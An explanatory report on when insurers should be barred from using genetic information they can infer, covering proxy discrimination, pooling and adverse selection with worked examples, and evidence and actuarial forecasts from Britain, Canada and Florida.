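# When Should Powerful Predictors Be Forbidden from Using Information They Can Infer?

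## Background: insurance pools, genetic prediction and bans on information

Some laws forbid a decision-maker from using a fact about a person even though it would make the decision more accurate. Genetic information is the clearest case. A DNA test can improve a life insurer's estimate of how long an applicant will live, but many countries forbid or restrict its use. In this report, a *predictor* is any model, from an actuarial table to a language model, that estimates an outcome for a person from data about them. The *forbidden variable* is the fact that must not influence the decision, and *permitted data* are everything the decision-maker may lawfully collect and use. But permitted data often contain indirect evidence of the forbidden variable, which a good predictor will detect.

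Suppose a woman in Britain applies for life insurance after learning from a home DNA test that she carries a variant for familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder that keeps cholesterol high. No doctor has diagnosed her. The disorder affects about 1 person in 313 and, without treatment, multiplies the risk of coronary artery disease by 10 to 17, according to the review *Integrating New Technologies in Lipidology*. Under the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance*, an agreement with the insurers' trade body, the insurer will not ask for her test result or take it into account.

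However, the insurer may have her cholesterol reading and know that she takes a statin and that heart disease runs in her family. *A Machine Learning Model to Aid Detection of Familial Hypercholesterolemia* describes a model that uses this kind of data to pick out likely carriers for confirmatory DNA sequencing. *Finding missed cases of familial hypercholesterolemia in health systems using machine learning* describes an older classifier, trained on hospital records at Stanford. It found 75% of the known patients in a test set, and 88% of the people it flagged had the condition. In a second hospital system, 85% of those flagged had it. But about one in twelve people in that second sample had the disorder, compared with roughly one in 250 in the population, so if an insurer screened ordinary applicants, a much larger share of the people flagged would be false alarms.

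So the insurer can obey the rule about the test and still charge a price that reflects part of what the test would have shown. We need to understand how insurers set prices before deciding whether the law should forbid that too, and how anyone could check.

### How an insurer sets a price

The *premium* is the price of cover, and its main part is the expected claim, which is the probability that the insurer will have to pay multiplied by the amount. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) gives an example from critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses one of the diseases on the policy. A man of 35 buys a contract that pays $100,000 if he develops prostate cancer by the age of 65. The average risk is 0.0547, so the expected claim is 0.0547 × $100,000, or $5,470. A real premium also covers expenses and profit,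 and customers pay it over many years, but the expected claim is the part that information about the customer can change.

Insurers gather that information in a process called underwriting. They ask about health, lifestyle and family history, and may want medical records, a blood test or an examination. They then sort applicants into *risk classes*, groups of customers who are charged the same price. In the prostate cancer example, the standard class holds men whose risk, judged without genetic data, is between 0.75 and 1.25 times the average, or about 4.1% to 6.8%. The average within the class is 5.21%, so the contract breaks even at $5,210 per man before costs. At that price, a man with the lowest risk in the class pays about $1,100 more than his expected claim, while a man with the highest risk pays about $1,600 less than his.

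This is *pooling*, which means charging people of different risk the same price, so that low risks subsidise high risks. *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* (Dixon, Horton and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, describing a risk pool as an arrangement in which the majority who never claim meet the cost of the minority who do. That is the purpose of insurance, and it would happen even if every member faced the same risk. In a pool of unequal risks, unlike one of equal risks, somebody might be able to predict who will subsidise whom. Banning insurers from using a predictive fact enlarges the subsidy from low risks to high risks, because people whom the insurer would have put in separate classes now pay the same price.

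Actuaries call a price fair when it matches the customer's risk. Competition pushes prices towards that level because, as Dixon and colleagues note, a single insurer that systematically overcharges some groups and undercharges others will not last. A legal ban on using certain information removes this pressure because it binds all insurers. Customers can still choose how much cover to buy, however, and those who know their own risk may choose accordingly. *Adverse selection*, which British insurers call anti-selection, is the tendency of people who know they are high risks to buy more cover than others at a common price.

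Life insurers have a particular reason to worry about it. The UK government (2026) explains in its three-year review of the *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* that they usually assess an applicant once, at the start, and cannot change the terms of most policies afterwards, although claims may arrive 50 or more years later. A mistake about future health therefore stays in the price for the life of the contract. Travel insurers cover emergencies over a few weeks, so they have little interest in genetic information.

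### What a genetic test can predict

The human genome has more than 3 billion locations, and most variation among people occurs at well under 5% of them. A *variant* is one of the alternative forms found at such a location. Some variants nearly determine whether a person develops a disease, while others change the probability too little to notice.

Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, is caused by a change in a single gene. Someone with the change is very likely to develop the disease, and the Association of British Insurers (ABI) says this is why the British code makes an exception for it. A genetic test for Huntington's gives an insurer nearly a yes-or-no answer about whether to expect a large claim. The disease affects fewer than one person in 10,000.

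High-risk variants in the BRCA genes sharply raise the chance of breast and ovarian cancer, but a carrier may develop neither. Geneticists call the share of carriers who develop a condition *penetrance*, and it is hard to measure. Doctors long offered tests mainly to families in which many members were already ill, and a variant looks more dangerous in those families than in people tested without such a history. Dixon and colleagues cite a study in which cancer-predisposing variants raised risk markedly less in people with no affected relatives. They also discuss the gene *MYBPC3*, some variants of which can cause a disease of the heart muscle. Many carriers have few or no symptoms, yet some report that insurers put up obstacles that their actual risk did not justify.

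Rare variants of this sort explain only a small part of who gets common diseases. Most of the genetic contribution to breast cancer, heart disease or diabetes comes from very many variants with tiny effects. A *polygenic index* adds them up. Let *x*₁ be the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that a person has of the first variant, and *w*₁ the weight that researchers have estimated for it, and so on through all *m* variants, of which a modern index may contain a million or more. The index is then

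G = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

If three variants have weights of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, a person with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 0.04 − 0.01 + 0 = 0.03. This score has no meaning on its own, so researchers compare it with other people's scores and fit a statistical model that converts it, together with age and other factors, into a probability of disease.

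The weights come from genome-wide association studies, in which researchers take a large group of people and test each variant in turn for a statistical link with the trait. Because each true effect is so small, chance differences between the people who happened to be in the study can easily swamp it. Azevedo and colleagues write the result as G = G\* + ε, where G\* is the index that perfect weights would give and ε is the accumulated error in the estimated ones. The error is independent of G\*, so the share of the index's variation that is real signal equals

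Var(G\*) / (Var(G\*) + Var(ε))

If the error varies as much as the signal, the share is one half. In the simplest case, the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of people studied, so a study four times as large would cut it to a quarter and raise the share to 1 / 1.25, or 80%. This improvement doesn't require discovering new genes, because the same variants predict better when researchers know their weights more precisely. For height, the trait that geneticists have studied most, a study of 5.4 million people produced an index that accounts for 45% of the variation among people of European ancestry.

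Even an index built from perfect weights could not be expected to explain more of a trait's variation than its *heritability*, the share that genetic differences account for. Environment and luck would account for the rest. The gains have also been uneven across ancestries. Azevedo and colleagues restricted their analysis to people of European ancestry because sufficiently strong indexes are not yet readily available for others.

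An index therefore gives an insurer quite different information from a Huntington's result. Dixon and colleagues quote a lifetime risk of ovarian cancer of 1.6% for the average woman and 2.1% for women whose index is in the top 5%. The index is a poor guide to whether a particular woman will fall ill, but a difference of half a percentage point matters financially over thousands of policies. An index also gives everybody a score, whereas a test for a rare variant matters only to a few families. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* points out that most people will score high for some diseases and low for others.

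### Four things a rule can forbid

The rule "insurers may not use genetic information" could forbid any of four things: collecting a genetic fact, inferring it, acting on it, or producing outcomes that differ by it.

Collecting is the most straightforward. An insurer collects a genetic fact when it asks about it on the application form, orders a test or obtains the result from someone else. Much of this leaves records, so an inspector checking whether an insurer asked for test results can start with the form.

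*Reconstruction* is when a model works out a fact from permitted data, whether or not anyone intended it to. For example, in *Machine Learning‐Based Detection of HbS and HbC Carriers*, Christensen, Kılıç and colleagues (2025) trained models to find people with the sickle-cell variant or a related one, HbC, using 32 routine blood measurements, age and sex from 469,248 people. Doctors cannot readily detect either variant from standard blood tests. Given one random carrier and one random non-carrier, the best model ranked the carrier higher about 95% of the time. Among Black participants alone, the logistic regression model did so 66% of the time, or 74% when the researchers trained it only on that group.

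The drop suggests that much of the models' apparent predictive ability came from recognising ancestry, which was never an input but is reflected in blood counts. The predictions were also far too imprecise to replace the test for individuals. When set to catch 95% of carriers, the best model flagged 1,554 carriers and about 103,000 people who carried neither variant. An insurer that prices thousands of policies can still profit from predictions this imprecise, because it only needs to be right on average.

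An insurer acts on a fact when it lets the fact change the offer or the price. If an applicant sends in a test result that nobody requested, the underwriter can set it aside, so the insurer holds the fact without acting on it. An insurer can also act on a fact it has never held. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access to BRCA testing for African Americans. The insurer has no test results and may not know why membership predicts claims. The likely reason is that members often come from families with BRCA-related cancers. Membership is then a *proxy*, a permitted variable whose predictive value comes from its link to the forbidden one. Prince and Schwarcz suggest checking for this by adding each applicant's genetic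 risk to the model, after which membership would probably stop predicting anything.

The same example shows that outcomes can differ by a trait nobody acted on. Black applicants would pay more on average because the group is aimed at them. But membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race, so race is probably not what makes membership useful. By Prince and Schwarcz's account, the insurer bases its prices on genetic risk, not race, although its prices differ by both.

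The British applicant with familial hypercholesterolaemia is a harder case. High cholesterol damages arteries whatever its cause. An insurer that charges the same for high cholesterol whether it comes from a gene or from diet will on average charge carriers of the variant more than other people, even if it never collected, inferred or acted on genetic information. Its pricing would still violate a rule against unequal outcomes. To comply, the insurer would have to rely less on cholesterol, a risk factor that no genetic ban was meant to restrict.

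### Where genetic bans apply

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 applies to health insurers and employers but not to life insurers. Florida passed a law in 2020 that covers life, disability and long-term care insurance. Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 forbids anyone to require a genetic test, or disclosure of its results, as a condition of providing goods and services, including insurance. Under the voluntary British code, insurers do not use predictive genetic test results for life, critical illness or income protection insurance, except results of Huntington's tests when the life cover exceeds £500,000. Australia's ban on life insurers using genetic test results began on 8 October 2026 (Cueto, 2026, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*). The ban also covers some inference, because the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic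 Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) defines genetic testing to include analysing biomarkers to infer a genotype.

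## What a ban on accurate information gains, and how it can break the pool

People who do not yet know whether they are low or high risks would all choose to make low risks subsidise high risks, out of self-interest as well as any charity towards the unlucky.

### Insurance against being a high risk

In a simple example, every customer in a market has wealth of 100 and may suffer a loss of 80. The average chance of the loss is 14%, and one customer in ten is at high risk. If everyone buys full cover, which repays the whole loss, expected claims are 0.14 × 80 = 11.2 per person. With no expenses or profit to cover, insurers charge each customer 11.2, and every customer ends with 88.8 whether or not the loss occurs.

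To compare this with other arrangements, we need a measure of how much people dislike risk. Economists often use logarithmic utility, in which the satisfaction from wealth *w* is ln *w*, so losing a given sum hurts more the poorer a person is. Someone who faces the average risk without insurance has an 86% chance of ending up with 100 and a 14% chance of ending up with 20. Their expected utility is 0.86 × ln 100 + 0.14 × ln 20, which equals ln 79.8, so they would find the gamble as good as having 79.8 for certain. Economists call this figure the *certainty equivalent*, and in the rest of the example "worth" refers to it. Going without insurance is worth 79.8 and the pooled policy is worth 88.8.

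Now suppose a predictor can sort the customers into nine-tenths who have a 5% chance of the loss and one-tenth who have a 95% chance. If insurers may use it, competition will push the price of full cover to 4 for low risks and 76 for high risks, which leaves them with 96 and 24. For a person who does not yet know their type, this is a gamble with a 90% chance of 96 and a 10% chance of 24, and it is worth 83.6. Everyone still has full insurance against the loss, but nobody is insured against turning out to be a high risk, which raises the price of cover by 72. A rule that made everybody pay 11.2 would provide that insurance.

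Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, gave the general argument. In his model, people hold claims to corn that pay out only in some states of the world, and they can share the risk by trading these claims while the outcome is unknown. If somebody announces the outcome before trading starts, it is too late to share the risk. People who happen to hold the right claims gain and the others lose, but the announcement produces no extra corn. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. In the insurance example, each customer would pay up to 5.2 (88.8 minus 83.6) to stop the predictor from being used. An article from the Geneva Association (2015), an insurance industry research body, calls the protection people have while nobody can tell the risks apart "premium risk insurance".

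Companies have good reason to build such predictors anyway. Hirshleifer showed that a person who learns the outcome privately can make a large profit by trading at the old prices, even if the community gains nothing. Likewise, if only one insurer had the sharp predictor, it could offer low risks a price of 10 instead of 11.2. Their expected claims are only 4, so it would earn 6 on each. That money had previously gone toward the claims of high risks, who would remain with its rivals. Prince and Schwarcz describe a similar pattern in the early history of insurance. Insurers at first pooled whole communities, but new competitors drew away the low risks with cheaper offers, and companies that refused to discriminate had to keep raising their prices.

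Hirshleifer's conclusion changes when people can use the information to produce something, as they often can with medical information. Suppose that high risks who learn their status can take a free treatment that cuts their chance of the loss from 95% to 70%. People are then about as well off with the predictor as without it, even if insurers price on it, and any better treatment would make the predictor worth having. But if everyone still paid a common price, the same treatment would lower that price to 9.2 and leave each customer with 90.8. As long as customers stay in the pool, people do best when doctors can use the information and insurers cannot. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a general model of this tension, in which public information helps people prepare for shocks but leaves them less able to insure one another.

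### Tests, past injustice and stereotypes

Prince and Schwarcz identify four purposes for laws against accurate discrimination. One is sharing risk, and another is to avoid deterring people from useful behaviour, such as taking a genetic test. If an untested person can buy cover at 11.2 but tested people pay according to their results, the test replaces a guaranteed 88.8 with a gamble worth 83.6. A sensible person might refuse the test unless its medical benefit was large. In the 1990s, advocates of a US law pointed to evidence that people were avoiding tests for this reason, and Congress later passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act largely to reassure such people. For a similar reason, some states forbid insurers to penalise victims of domestic violence, who might otherwise stay away from doctors or the police.

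This purpose depends on what people believe about insurers as well as what insurers do. Prince and Schwarcz cite a survey from 2000 that found the laws then in force had not reduced patients' fear of discrimination. They also point out that people who suspect that a model draws inferences from their online activity may avoid more than they need to, including support groups for carriers of a BRCA variant.

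A third purpose is to stop past discrimination from continuing to harm people. If a group has poorer health or lower incomes because of earlier mistreatment, a company using an accurate predictor will charge members of that group more, which leaves them poorer still. This argument is strongest for race. It applies less directly to most genetic variants linked to disease, which people inherit whether or not anyone has mistreated their group.

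Finally, a law may protect people from being treated as typical members of a group. In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that a pension scheme could not require women to contribute more than men for the same monthly benefit because women on average live longer. The majority reasoned that many women do not outlive the average man. Chief Justice Burger replied in dissent that nobody can know how long a particular person will live, so the average is as close to individual treatment as an employer can get. Prices based on the sharp predictor raise the same difficulty, because one in twenty high-risk people will never suffer the loss but must still pay 76. But the pooled price of 11.2 is also an average, taken over an even larger group. The objection to stereotypes therefore explains why some groupings are offensive better than it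 shows that everyone should pay the same.

Prince and Schwarcz stress that all four purposes concern what happens to people, not what a decision-maker intends. An insurer that reconstructs a forbidden variable from permitted data can therefore defeat all four without intending to.

### The case for accurate prices

The main moral objection to a ban is *actuarial fairness*, the principle that prices should match risk. If the sharp predictor's two groups are pooled, each low risk pays 11.2 for cover that costs the insurer 4. The surplus from nine low risks is 64.8, which equals what one high risk saves by paying 11.2 instead of 76. Low risks may reasonably ask why they should fund this subsidy rather than taxpayers in general. Taxpayers would pay according to their income, whereas pooling can make a poor low-risk customer subsidize a rich high-risk one.

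Bad luck can't justify a ban that covers only genetic tests, because it also causes other medical risks. Defenders of a ban answer that nobody deserves to pay more for the genes they were born with, but nobody deserves a childhood cancer either, and insurers may usually charge more for that. Under such a ban, a person with an unlucky variant may pay 11.2 while someone with the same risk from an illness pays 76. A consistent rule would either let insurers use genetic results like other medical facts or forbid them from using any medical facts.

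In *Genetic information, insurance, and a pluralistic approach to justice*, Pugh objects that critics of the British compromise often rely on somewhat idealised assumptions and on theories of justice that would require rebuilding the whole insurance industry. He favours weighing several principles instead. This is a reasonable defence of a limited ban, but it gives up the claim that genes are special because people do not choose them. The ban then needs a more specific justification, such as keeping people willing to take genetic tests.

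Turner (2022), of the reinsurer Swiss Re, notes that life insurance is entirely voluntary for most people and that demand responds strongly to price. If a policy is poor value, they buy the minimum or nothing. The size of the subsidy therefore matters to high-risk people too, because low-risk people can avoid paying it by not buying insurance.

A common price can also weaken the incentive to prevent losses. Suppose a customer could spend 2 on a measure that lowers their chance of the loss from 14% to 10%. Expected claims would fall by 3.2. If the insurer may reward the measure, it can cut the premium by that amount and the customer gains 1.2. If it must charge everyone the same, the saving is spread across the whole pool and the customer gets back almost none of the 2 they spent. Dionne and Rothschild (2014), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, give smoking as an example. When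 people differ only in how much they enjoy smoking, pricing on it is efficient, because smokers pay for their extra claims and can decide whether the pleasure is worth the extra premium.

This is a weak argument against a ban on test results, because nobody can change the gene variants they inherited. It is stronger when the ban extends to proxies that customers can influence. Someone may lower their high cholesterol with drugs or diet, but an insurer that must ignore the reading because it reveals a gene cannot reward them for it.

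### How a pool unravels

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how hidden differences in quality can destroy a market, with used cars as his main example. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an owner will sell for any price at or above the car's quality. Buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality, so every sale would benefit both sides. But only owners know their cars' quality.

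If the going price is 2, all owners are willing to sell, and the average quality is 1, so buyers will pay only 1.5. At that price, the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the average quality falls to 0.75. Buyers will now pay only about 1.13, so more owners withdraw. At any price, the average quality of the cars on offer is half the price, and buyers will pay only three-quarters of the price, so no cars are sold.

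In insurance, the customers hold the private information, and the price rises instead of falling. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance at any price. As premiums rise, the people who still apply are increasingly those who expect to need treatment. In a 1956 survey of 2,809 families, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. These figures fit his explanation but do not establish it, because many Americans had group insurance through their jobs, as Akerlof noted, and retirement would have reduced coverage even without adverse selection.

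The same process can stop before the market disappears. Suppose wealth is still 100 and the loss is still 80, but customers' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 28%, so the average is still 14%. All customers know their own risk, and insurers must charge everyone the same. A customer with risk *p* will pay at most 100 × (1 − 0.2^*p*) for full cover, and leaves if the price is higher. Insurers then have to raise the price to match the average risk of those who remain.

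| Round | Price | Customers leave if their risk is below | Share still insured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11.20 | 7.4% | 74% |
| 2 | 14.15 | 9.5% | 66% |
| 3 | 14.99 | 10.1% | 64% |
| 4 | 15.24 | 10.3% | 63% |
| Final | 15.34 | 10.3% | 63% |

More than a third of the customers end up without insurance, and the rest pay 37% more than the original price. The departures are wasteful. A customer with a 7% risk has expected claims of 5.6 and would pay up to 10.7, so both sides would gain at a price of 8. But an insurer forbidden to distinguish this customer from the others cannot offer that price.

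The spiral stops here because the remaining customers dislike risk enough to subsidise less healthy customers. If risks are more widely spread or people mind risk less, it may not stop. Dionne and Rothschild give a case in which every possible price attracts only customers whose claims would exceed it, so the market vanishes. In other cases, such as the one in the table, a ban makes insurance more expensive and leaves some people uninsured, but does not destroy the pool.

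### Coarse and sharp predictors

How much unravelling a ban causes depends on how well customers can predict their own losses. In the earlier market, one customer in ten is a high risk. Suppose first that customers know their type from a coarse predictor, which gives low risks a 10% chance of the loss and high risks a 50% chance. Being uninsured is worth 85.1 to a low risk. The pooled policy leaves them with 88.8, so they stay even though they pay 11.2 for cover that costs the insurer only 8 on average. The ban therefore works well here without compulsory insurance.

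With the sharp predictor, which separates risks of 5% and 95%, going uninsured is worth 92.3 to low risks, so they leave the pool. Insurers then cover only high risks and must charge 76. High risks still buy, because insurance leaves them with 24 and going uninsured is worth only 21.7 to them.

High risks would have paid the same 76 without the ban, so it has not helped them. Low risks could have bought full cover for 4 and kept 96, but now they are uninsured and face a gamble worth 92.3. *The Implications of the Right to be Forgotten for Cancer Survivors* (2023) describes the same extreme case for rules that stop insurers from asking about old cancers. Once everyone without a previous illness has left, nobody remains to subsidise the protected group, so it gets the terms it would have received under full risk pricing.

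The three regimes can be compared by their worth to people who do not yet know their type.

| Regime | Coarse predictor | Sharp predictor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone must buy at a common price | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Insurers price according to risk | 88.2 | 83.6 |
| A ban, with voluntary purchase | 88.8 | 80.6 |

The gain from pooling over risk pricing grows as prediction improves, from 0.6 with the coarse predictor to 5.2 with the sharp one. But low risks also have more to gain by leaving the pool. If the average risk stays at 14% and one person in ten is a high risk, the voluntary pool breaks when the low group's risk falls below about 7.4%, which puts the high group's at about 74%. Beyond that point, a ban that doesn't keep low risks in the pool is worse than no ban. With the sharp predictor, such a ban leaves people with barely more than the 79.8 they would have without insurance.

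In theory, making insurance compulsory removes the problem, because low-risk people cannot leave the pool. Dionne and Rothschild also show that a government could in principle do better than a ban by providing some basic cover to everyone at the same price and letting insurers price additional cover by risk. But they advise "extreme caution" in applying this result, because a government may not know how large a subsidy the basic cover must replace, especially while genetic testing is changing quickly.

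### When insurers can sell partial cover

So far the example has allowed only full cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, let insurers choose the amount of cover as well as the price. They found that competition can then break even a pool that low-risk customers would otherwise be content to join.

Under the coarse predictor, everyone pays 11.2 for full cover. A new insurer then offers a policy that costs 5 and repays 40 of a loss of 80. A low risk who buys it will have 95 without a loss and 55 with one, which is worth 89.9 to them, more than the pool's 88.8. The same policy is worth only 72.3 to a high risk, so high risks stay in the pool. The new insurer therefore attracts only low risks, whose expected claims are 4, and earns 1 on each on average. It can identify them without asking anything, because only low risks choose the smaller policy.

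This success does not last. The original pool now contains only high risks, so its price rises to 40. That would leave high risks with 60, so they too switch to the half-cover policy. The newcomer's claims rise to an average of 5.6 per customer, and it starts losing money. To keep high risks away, it must reduce its cover to about 23% of the loss, for a price of 1.85. High risks then have no reason to switch, and the policy is worth 88.95 to low risks.

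Economists call this a *separating* arrangement. High risks buy full cover and low risks buy a small policy, each at a price that matches their risk. The ban again fails to help high risks, who would have paid the same 40 without it. Its only effect is to deprive low risks of most of their cover. Low risks cannot just tell the insurer that they are healthy, because everybody would say so, and they prove it by accepting a policy that high risks would find inadequate. With the sharp predictor, the policy that low risks could buy shrinks to about 3% of the loss.

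Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that sometimes no set of policies is stable. If there are few high risks, subsidising them costs each low risk little, and a pooled policy with moderate cover can attract everyone away from the separating ones. A smaller policy can then draw low risks out of that pool, and the cycle begins again. The example is unstable in this way, but with the sharp predictor the margin is tiny. Low risks value the best pooled policy at 92.71 and the separating one at 92.66, and they would prefer the separating one if 11% of customers were high risks instead of 10%.

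Later economists avoided this instability by changing the assumptions about how insurers compete, which affects whether a ban can help anyone. Dionne and Rothschild mainly use a model in which insurers expect rivals to withdraw policies that lose money, and one policy can subsidise another. Low risks may then be willing to subsidise high risks, because high risks with a better deal are less tempted to buy the policy meant for low risks, so insurers can sell low risks more cover. For the sharp predictor, this gives high risks full cover and leaves them with about 32 instead of 24. Low risks get cover for roughly 15% of the loss, and the arrangement is worth 92.9 to them. The whole arrangement is worth 83.6 to people who do not yet know their type, the same as risk pricing.

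The conclusion that the ban helps nobody therefore depends on how insurers compete. In this version high risks gain, but their gain comes from low risks, who lose most of their insurance. The result is still far below the 88.8 that everyone would have if the pool held together.

It also means that counting insured people may miss much of the damage. Dionne and Rothschild cite a study of New York, which banned insurers from basing health premiums for individuals and small groups on individual risk. The study found no significant fall in the share of people with insurance, but a marked shift towards less generous policies.

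### How customers come to know their risk

The example also assumes that all customers know their type, but many will know it only if they take a test. Suppose that nobody has taken one yet, and that everyone has full cover at 11.2 under a ban. One customer considers taking the sharp test in private. There is a nine in ten chance that the result will be good, and they can then drop their insurance. Being uninsured is worth 92.3 to a low risk. If the result is bad, they can keep the pooled policy, which is worth 88.8. Taking the test is therefore worth 91.9, compared with 88.8 for not taking it, so the customer gains from the test even if it has no medical use.

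Every other customer can reason the same way. If they all take the test, the pool breaks and the arrangement is worth 80.6 to each of them beforehand. By making tests safe to take, the ban encourages customers to acquire the private knowledge that can break the pool. Conley (2019), a sociologist who works with polygenic indexes, noted that at least 15 million Americans already had access to their own genome-wide data. He argued that restricting insurers' access will not protect the market for long-term care insurance, because governments cannot stop people from calculating their own risks.

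Siegelman (2004) argues that adverse selection is a smaller threat in practice than theory often suggests. The example exaggerates the threat in some respects, because its customers all dislike risk equally and respond to small differences in value, whereas a healthy but cautious person might keep a policy that is poor value. On the other hand, Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that a pool can fail even if customers don't know their risk accurately. If low-risk customers worry less about losses than high-risk customers do, an insurer can draw them away with a smaller policy even when everybody believes their own risk is average.

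The single price is also a simplification. Insurers under a genetic ban can still sort customers into risk classes by age, smoking and diagnosed illness, so genetic information matters only for the differences that remain within a class, which may be modest. A customer who learns from a polygenic index that their risk is 12% instead of 14% would still pay up to 17.6 for full cover that costs 11.2, so they have no reason to go without it.

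## What has happened where genetic information was restricted

A ban damages an insurance pool only if enough customers know something about their own risk and act on it. Britain, Canada and Florida have all restricted life insurers' use of genetic tests for at least five years, so any damage might have begun to show there.

### Prices in Britain, Canada and Florida

In November 2025, Anya Prince, the law professor who wrote about proxy discrimination with Schwarcz, reviewed the evidence for US state legislators drafting a model law. Prince (2025) found no indication that Florida's 2020 law had affected premiums, and no evidence that restrictions had destabilised the market in Canada, which passed its ban in 2017, or in Britain, where insurers have accepted limits for more than 25 years. In *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Genetic Information*, Hoy and Durnin (2012) had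 already reported no apparent significant harm in the many European countries with similar rules.

The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade body, replies that five years is too short to judge Florida's restriction. Britain's longer record is a partial answer, but British insurers gave up less information. They can still ask about family history, which often reveals a rare variant before any test does, and they can see Huntington's test results for the largest policies.

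Canada is more informative because actuaries there forecast a ban's effects. Bob Howard, a former president of the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, warned in the institute's *Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2014) that a ban could raise premiums for term insurance, which covers a fixed number of years, by 30% for men and 50% for women. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries (2016) repeated these figures to Parliament and asked for an exception for large policies. It argued that nearly everyone would pay more so that less than 1% of the population could benefit. Hoy and Durnin, writing for Canada's Privacy Commissioner, had predicted no significant effect in the near term. Parliament passed the ban without the exception.

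Life insurers set prices in advance, so if Canadian companies had believed Howard's forecast, they would have had reason to charge more for new policies in 2017, before any genetic carriers died. The argument that more time is needed is weaker for premiums than for claims. It is stronger in Florida, because a company that sells the same policy across the United States may not bother to reprice it for one state.

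However, Prince cites no study that compares premiums before and after a ban, or between places with and without one. Somebody would probably have noticed a rise of 30% or 50%, but ordinary price changes could easily hide a rise of 2%.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

According to Prince, actuarial forecasts of the rise in premiums range from a fraction of 1% to 12%. The 12% comes from the same model by Howard that produced the warnings of 30% and 50%. *The Impact of Genetic Testing on Life Insurance Mortality* (Lombardo, 2018) rebuilds that model for the United States on behalf of the Society of Actuaries and lets readers see which assumptions matter.

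The model covers 13 conditions, each linked to a rare variant, including BRCA-related breast cancer, Huntington's disease and several heart disorders. For each condition, Lombardo multiplies the number of carriers by the probability of each step leading to a policy. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, accounts for the most policies. About 1 in 500 Americans, or 640,000 people, carry a variant for it. Lombardo expects people to buy policies between the ages of 20 and 54, a group that makes up 47% of the population. He assumes that one person in 30 takes a genetic test each year and that 75% of those testing positive apply for life insurance. Insurers turn away 5% of applicants for unrelated reasons and detect the extra risk in a quarter of cases from family history or other evidence. That leaves about 5,300 new policies a year.

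For all 13 conditions together, 19,319 policies would belong to people who bought because of a test, compared with 10 million ordinary new policies. That is fewer than 2 in every 1,000, yet Lombardo estimates that they would add 4% to 8% to the cost of claims on new business. One reason is that each of these buyers takes out $700,000 of cover, a little over four times the average, so together they hold about 0.8% of all new cover. They are also more likely to die early, and Lombardo assumes that only 0.5% of those who will develop the disease give up their policies each year, compared with 6.3% of ordinary customers. At those rates, leaving deaths aside, 90% of the first group would still be insured after 20 years, but only 27% of the second.

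The low forecasts come from a British model by Macdonald and Yu. In the model, as Lombardo describes it, people with bad results were more likely to buy insurance, but they bought normal amounts.

| Model | Cover bought after a positive test | Predicted cost of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Macdonald and Yu | Normal amount | About 0.1% of premium income, or 0.4–0.8% if insurers also lose family history |
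| Lombardo | $700,000, just over four times the average | 4–8% of claims on new policies |
| Howard | $900,000, ten times the average | 12% of claims |

In Lombardo's model, the added claims rise in proportion to the size of these policies. If carriers bought average policies instead, his 4–8% would fall to roughly 1–1.7%. If the testing rate were also halved, it would fall to 0.5–0.9%, which is close to the British results. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how people behave, and neither side had good data on that. Lombardo describes both assumptions as highly subjective. He chose $700,000 as a large amount that would not look unreasonable to an underwriter, and he found no suitable figures to check his testing rate against, which implies that 10.7 million Americans take a test every year.

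Howard assumed that 75% of people with a positive result would buy ten times the average cover. Prince criticises this assumption, but her footnote wrongly attributes it to Lombardo. Lombardo also used 75%, but with policies of about four times the average, and he reports the 12% as Howard's result. Unlike Howard, he excluded people under 20, who would be unlikely to qualify financially for so much cover, and people over 54, who would probably already have symptoms. These age limits alone cut the projected claims by more than half.

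The 12% is also a share of the cost of all claims, including those of customers who die in old age. In Howard's model, deaths among insured people aged 20 to 60 rose much more, by 36% for men and 58% for women. Few insured people die at those ages, so a small number of extra deaths is a large percentage increase. Term policies mostly cover these ages, which is presumably why the same model could support a warning of 50%.

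### What people buy after a test

The clearest evidence that people act on genetic knowledge comes from Huntington's disease and long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing and help with daily life. *Private Information about Health Risks Can Undermine Insurance Markets*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a perfectly predictive test for the disease has existed since 1993. People who carry the mutation can expect to begin declining between the ages of 30 and 50 and may then need increasing care for about 20 years, so the insurance is worth far more to them than to most customers.

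In *Genetic Adverse Selection*, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) studied people at risk of Huntington disease and found that carriers of the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. They concluded that even a fairly limited increase in genetic information might threaten the private market for this insurance.

The test result may explain only part of that difference. According to figures reproduced by the blog Healthcare Economist, 10% of the general population owned a policy, compared with 50% of people at genetic risk and between 50% and 75% of those with a positive test. Many people at risk have never taken the test but have watched a parent decline. On these figures, they are already five times as likely as other people to own a policy, and a positive result can raise their rate by at most half. An insurer that is allowed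 to ask about family history can identify most of these customers without seeing a test.

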